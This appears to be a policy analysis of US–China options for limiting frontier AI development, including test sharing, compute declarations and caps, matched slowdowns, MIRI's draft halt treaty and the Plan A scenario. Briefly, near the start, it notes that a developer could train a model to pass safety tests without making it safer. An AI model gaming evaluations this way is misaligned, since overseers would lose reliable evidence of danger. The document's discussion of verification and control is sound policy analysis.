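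By sharing safety tests, each side would save work and might learn about dangers it had missed. But people can learn from a detailed test how to misuse a model, and a developer can use it to train a model to pass without making it safer. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The governments could compare how they select testers, report failures and decide whether a result is serious, while keeping the test questions secret.

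Open-weight models would be good for practice, because American and Chinese testers could each examine the same published model and compare scores without exposing a private one. If one team found a dangerous ability that the other missed, the two could look for the reason. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint exercise of this kind in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1.

Such exercises would also show whether a partner was holding back. A government that shared only weak tests would not break any clear rule, but its tests would miss abilities that the other side already knew a model had. Weak tests could be an honest mistake, so they would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of bad faith.

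Exchanging tests is more likely to change behavior than a statement about nuclear launches, because a developer can use a better test whether or not it trusts the government that supplied it. The tests matter only if someone acts on the results. The German Marshall Fund describes a nominally voluntary American review of models before release, while China requires developers to assess many AI services before offering them to the public. If both countries added the same biological test to these checks and delayed models that failed it, the exchange would produce a modest limit without a treaty.

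## Limits on training and development

A failed safety test gives a government evidence of danger, but a limit on training would hold back models that nobody has built yet. The U.S. and China would both give up progress to avoid a harm they can only predict, and neither has proposed such a limit. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The think tank notes that this could mean either that Washington would reconsider if China cooperated or that it would not reconsider at all.

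### Declaring compute

In a declaration of compute, each country would list its large data centers and the AI chips in them, and perhaps its largest training runs. According to the United Nations review of verification, inspectors can already check, or will soon be able to check, the amount of compute, its rough location and how it is divided between training and everyday use. A declaration would not limit anything by itself, but any later cap would depend on it.

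The United States would reveal little by declaring its civilian data centers, because outsiders can already estimate how many chips it has. China would have to reveal much more, including its smuggled Nvidia chips and its factories' records, so it would probably refuse to provide a full list today. Neither government would want to list its military sites.

A narrower exchange might suit both governments. They could swap confidential lists of civilian sites that use more than ten megawatts, which satellites can usually find anyway. Suppose Beijing declared 800,000 chips at these sites while American intelligence expected a million. Either the American estimate would be wrong or a fifth of the chips would be missing, and officials could investigate the discrepancy before any limit depended on the answer.

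The main difficulty is the smuggled chips. After November's American chip rule, Beijing would find it harder to believe a promise not to punish the companies that hold them.

### Capping the size of training runs

A cap would set the maximum number of calculations that a developer may use to train one model. How much each country would give up depends mostly on how high the cap is. If the two governments set it at ten times the size of today's largest run, and the largest runs grew fourfold every year, American companies would reach it in about 20 months. Chinese companies have fewer chips and would reach it later, so Beijing could accept the cap without giving up much. Washington would eventually lose one use of its biggest advantage, its larger supply of chips, though American companies could still use the extra chips to serve more customers.

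A cap at or below today's level would be much worse for Washington, because Chinese developers could catch up without breaking it. American officials would have a reason to accept it only if they thought larger training runs were more dangerous than useful, and the administration has not said so.

Algorithmic progress makes it hard to know how much a compute cap would slow AI down. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. After two years under a fixed cap, developers could therefore reach capabilities that would take 9 to 3,600 times the capped amount of compute today. The cap would slow progress considerably if the lowest estimate is right, but would hardly matter if the highest is.

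Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of both countries' AI chips, since a developer could spread a banned training run over several sites. No one has yet shown that inspectors can do this on a national scale. Once such a system exists, there might be room for agreement on a high cap, because neither side would give up much at first. A low cap would require both the inspection system and a large change in how the U.S. government views the danger.

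### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown or specify what pacing would involve. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it.

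The Institute for Progress (IFP) examined the letter's three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to pace AI development is a good response. It found empirical support for rapid automation, but mostly qualitative arguments for the other two claims. It still recommends 23 preparatory measures, including building a fully verifiable data center and developing ways to monitor another country's compute without its help.

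Some of these measures could widen the bargaining range by making inspection less intrusive. Others, such as tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, would give the United States more leverage, but Beijing would see them as the containment it already complains about.

A matched slowdown could be a fixed wait between model generations, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in American law. IFP prefers a conditional version, in which experts would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to serving customers. Officials who disagree about how fast AI will improve could accept the same rule, because those who expect slow progress would not expect it to apply.

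An equal wait would preserve the American lead, so it would suit Washington better than a low cap. For the same reason, Beijing might ask for something extra, as the trailing country does in Roussel and colleagues' model. The best public evidence of Beijing's terms is a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a statement of Chinese conditions for the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked the two sides to separate genuine security threats from competition, and asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies too. CCTV also raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The post does not commit the government, but it is closer to an offer than anything in the official statements.

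Center for American Progress built its own proposal around the Chinese distinction. It wanted the September talks to produce five things:

- an emergency line for AI safety
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
- a statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control

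None of these would have slowed a training run. The September agreement on an incident channel and a regular dialogue came close to two of them, but the governments have not announced a definition of a threat. Without one, they cannot agree on a conditional slowdown.

A limit on using a new model to improve the next one would be harder to inspect than a cap, because a company does this work on its own chips and it can look much like ordinary use. Checking would require detailed logs or evaluators inside the laboratory, and neither country is likely to admit the other's evaluators.

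Short waits would at least limit the damage from cheating. Suppose the two countries agree to ten 14-day waits, and each learns after every wait whether the other complied. A country that cheats gains at most 14 days before its rival stops waiting. With one 140-day wait and a check only at the end, it could gain 140 days. A first agreement might therefore cover one short wait after a specified event, such as a model passing an agreed threshold for automated research.

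### The MIRI draft: a halt

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published a draft treaty for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would cover a training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

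Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data center. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and small companies. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. A small unmonitored group could therefore break the rules on medium-sized runs fairly quickly, but not the ban on large ones.

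MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps developers evade monitoring. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would make sure permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of secret research.

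The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge of the agreement. They would first use export controls to keep chips from countries outside the agreement, then apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, they would take stronger measures. The halt could last for decades. The draft suggests lifting it only after researchers have built a record, over several years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend).

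The plan would centralize computing and track scientists, giving governments powers they could abuse. MIRI acknowledges this but argues that a race is worse, since it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. It suggests narrow legal authority, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. These may work better in the United States than in China, where courts and the press have less power to stop misuse.

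There is currently no sign of a bargaining range for a halt. MIRI says that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to one, and that the United States would be giving up its lead by halting. American politicians are cautious even about much weaker measures. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that only two potential Democratic presidential candidates, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, had expressed any support for a pause on data centers. About half did not respond.

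China would benefit from ending a race it is losing, but it would have to open its chip factories and question its scientists on behalf of a rival.

MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade both governments to accept a halt. The argument is strong if a halt would remove most of that risk. If officials thought that secret projects would leave the risk at 8%, they would be accepting the most intrusive inspections ever proposed for a reduction of two percentage points. Better verification would therefore matter even to leaders who already believed in the danger.

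### Plan A: a managed slowdown

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, tells the story of a US–China deal that slows AI down without stopping it for good. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors call the deal Plan A and present it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal and arrives in 2040 with it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the scenario at length, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, describe the stages in between:

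| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race. They take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centers that both can audit. |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. AI research is public. |
| 2032 | Caps on chips and robots allow fourfold growth a year. The American caps are 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. |
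| About 2035 | Progress almost stops once AI matches the best human experts at nearly all tasks. These systems work on alignment inside sealed data centers. |
| About 2040 | AI systems that researchers consider aligned get the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows. |

Astral Codex Ten allows about ten years for the alignment work, although the scenario's dates leave only about five.

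The plan offers China a guaranteed tie in a race it expects to lose. The United States could inspect Chinese data centers, but American companies would have to publish the algorithms that help keep them ahead. American officials would accept this only if they concluded that winning the race was too dangerous. In the scenario, they reach this conclusion after a series of alarming advances in AI.

The plan also lets both countries build up an enormous amount of compute. The American cap for 2032 is more than 200 times the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and three more years of fourfold annual growth would multiply it by 64. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, this compute could set off a much faster race than the one the deal had prevented. In Gan's model, which did not include Plan A's safeguards, a pause stopped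 being worthwhile after 18.9 months at the same fourfold growth rate.

The main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country disable the other's chips. In Forethought's description, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. This would create a severe penalty for cheating, but it would also give China power over much of the American economy, which is probably more than the United States would accept today.

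*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to make compute visible but contains no procedure for making decisions. The two governments would have to decide repeatedly how far to raise the ceiling, and a disagreement could stop all progress or end the deal. They could also disagree about the robot caps. *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that a cap per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on each country's existing numbers. It suggests leaving robots out of the first agreement.

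*AI 2040* also includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, which would ban AI research in all major countries for an unspecified time and make progress at least ten times slower. In the discussion after the launch, a member of the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Plan S would involve less compute, but both countries would lose the economic growth that gives them a reason to stay in the deal.

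### Algorithms, military projects, other countries and companies

Better algorithms would also weaken MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips. Today, 16 H100s would take five years to train a 10^24-operation model. If algorithms improved threefold every year, the same chips could train an equivalent model in about 67 days after three years. If algorithms improved 60-fold in one year, training would then take 30 days. This is why MIRI would also restrict research.

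Plan A would instead publish the research and slow algorithmic progress in other ways. A commenter on the launch post argued that publication would spread dangerous methods and that restricting what researchers could share would delay them. The team replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter added that if only the two governments knew an extremely efficient method, both could use it in secret.

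Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. But if published algorithms still improved threefold every year, such a project could reach the pre-deal frontier in about three years. To keep secret projects behind that frontier for longer, the deal would also have to slow algorithmic progress.

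Military projects are harder to include. Barnett thinks governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centers or classified research programs, and might stockpile chips if they see a ban coming. Inspectors could partly get around this by counting chips at the factory. If a factory made a million chips and inspectors found 980,000 at civilian sites, the armed forces could have no more than 20,000. That would limit the size of any secret military project without inspectors having to enter a base. But Barnett says training a frontier model may take as few as 10,000 chips, so the two governments would have to agree on a smaller military exemption and reduce it as algorithms improved.

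Other countries could also undermine a deal by refusing to sign. MIRI estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China halt would probably last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up. The pause in Gan's main example is about as long as the second estimate, so a short deal could begin with just the US and China, though a longer one would need more members.

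The United States and China have been recruiting other countries to AI initiatives, but not to agree on limits. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed an American-backed declaration on AI opportunity in June. Pax Silica, the American technology supply group, includes Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. The founders of China's WAICO include Brazil and ten African countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If the American and Chinese governments agreed on a halt, they could together withhold chips from most countries that refused to join. Plan A would also offer those countries data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Neither approach would recover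 chips that a country already had.

Companies have good reasons to resist as well. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that American laboratories and data centers are private property, that Congress controls the budget, and that courts could block a president who tried to reorganize the industry. Emergency action is easier. In 2026 the administration used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress. But that is a much smaller intervention than forcing a company to publish its algorithms or accept foreign inspectors for a decade.

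Some companies would welcome a common limit because it would also slow their rivals. But they might not accept Plan A, which would require more of them than a matched slowdown because they would lose the secrets that set them apart.

### Act now, or wait for an accident?

Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. The paper lists 15 ways this could happen, including smuggling, training spread over many small sites, better algorithms and growing public dependence on AI.

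The creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be the most important change, because it would make limits much harder to verify. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so. Inspectors would have to monitor small groups of chips all over the world instead of a limited number of large data centers.

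Barnett considers five of the 15 changes almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the development of dangerous models. Nobody can make researchers forget an algorithm, for example. Four other changes are reversible, and three of these are political: company influence, weak enforcement and refusal of international inspection, which a new president can change.

Others think leaders will act only after a serious scare. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens during crises, and that a plan should be ready when one comes. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* also expects governments to make a deal only after a series of alarms frightens them. The events of 2026 partly support this view, since the break-in at Hugging Face did not lead to a limit and it would presumably take something worse to produce one.

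Waiting for an accident to persuade both leaders to accept limits is risky. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of such an accident and a 15% chance that limits become unenforceable because control over chips and models is lost. The chance that the accident comes first is then about 53%, counting it as too late if both happen in the same year. If preparation cut the 15% risk to 5%, the figure would rise to 79%. The accident might also be the release of a dangerous model, and the warning would then come after the best time to act. IFP adds that frightened politicians may choose a bad policy, such as a general ban on data centers.

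Verification equipment may also improve over time, and Beijing may come to accept inspections it would refuse today. Barnett's argument therefore supports keeping the option of a limit more than imposing one immediately. Governments can track new chips, test verification equipment and protect the weights of dangerous models without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Leaders would still have to decide whether to impose a limit, and a serious accident may persuade them to do so.

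| Limit | Overlap in late 2026 | Inspection needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential declaration of large civilian data centers | Possible on narrow terms | Chip counts and factory records | Beijing would expose its smuggled chips |
| Cap well above today's largest training runs | Possible if inspection works | Accounts for nearly all AI chips | Better algorithms could make it meaningless |
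| Cap at or below today's largest runs | Unlikely | Accounts for nearly all AI chips | Washington would give up much of its compute advantage |
| Matched slowdown | Unlikely, except perhaps for a short, conditional wait | Evidence of how laboratories use their own models | No shared definition of the danger |
| Plan A | None visible | Joint control of chips, shared audits and public research | Each country would give its rival power over its AI |
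| MIRI's halt | None visible | Monitoring of all but the smallest groups of chips, and of researchers | Neither leader seems to think the risk is high enough |
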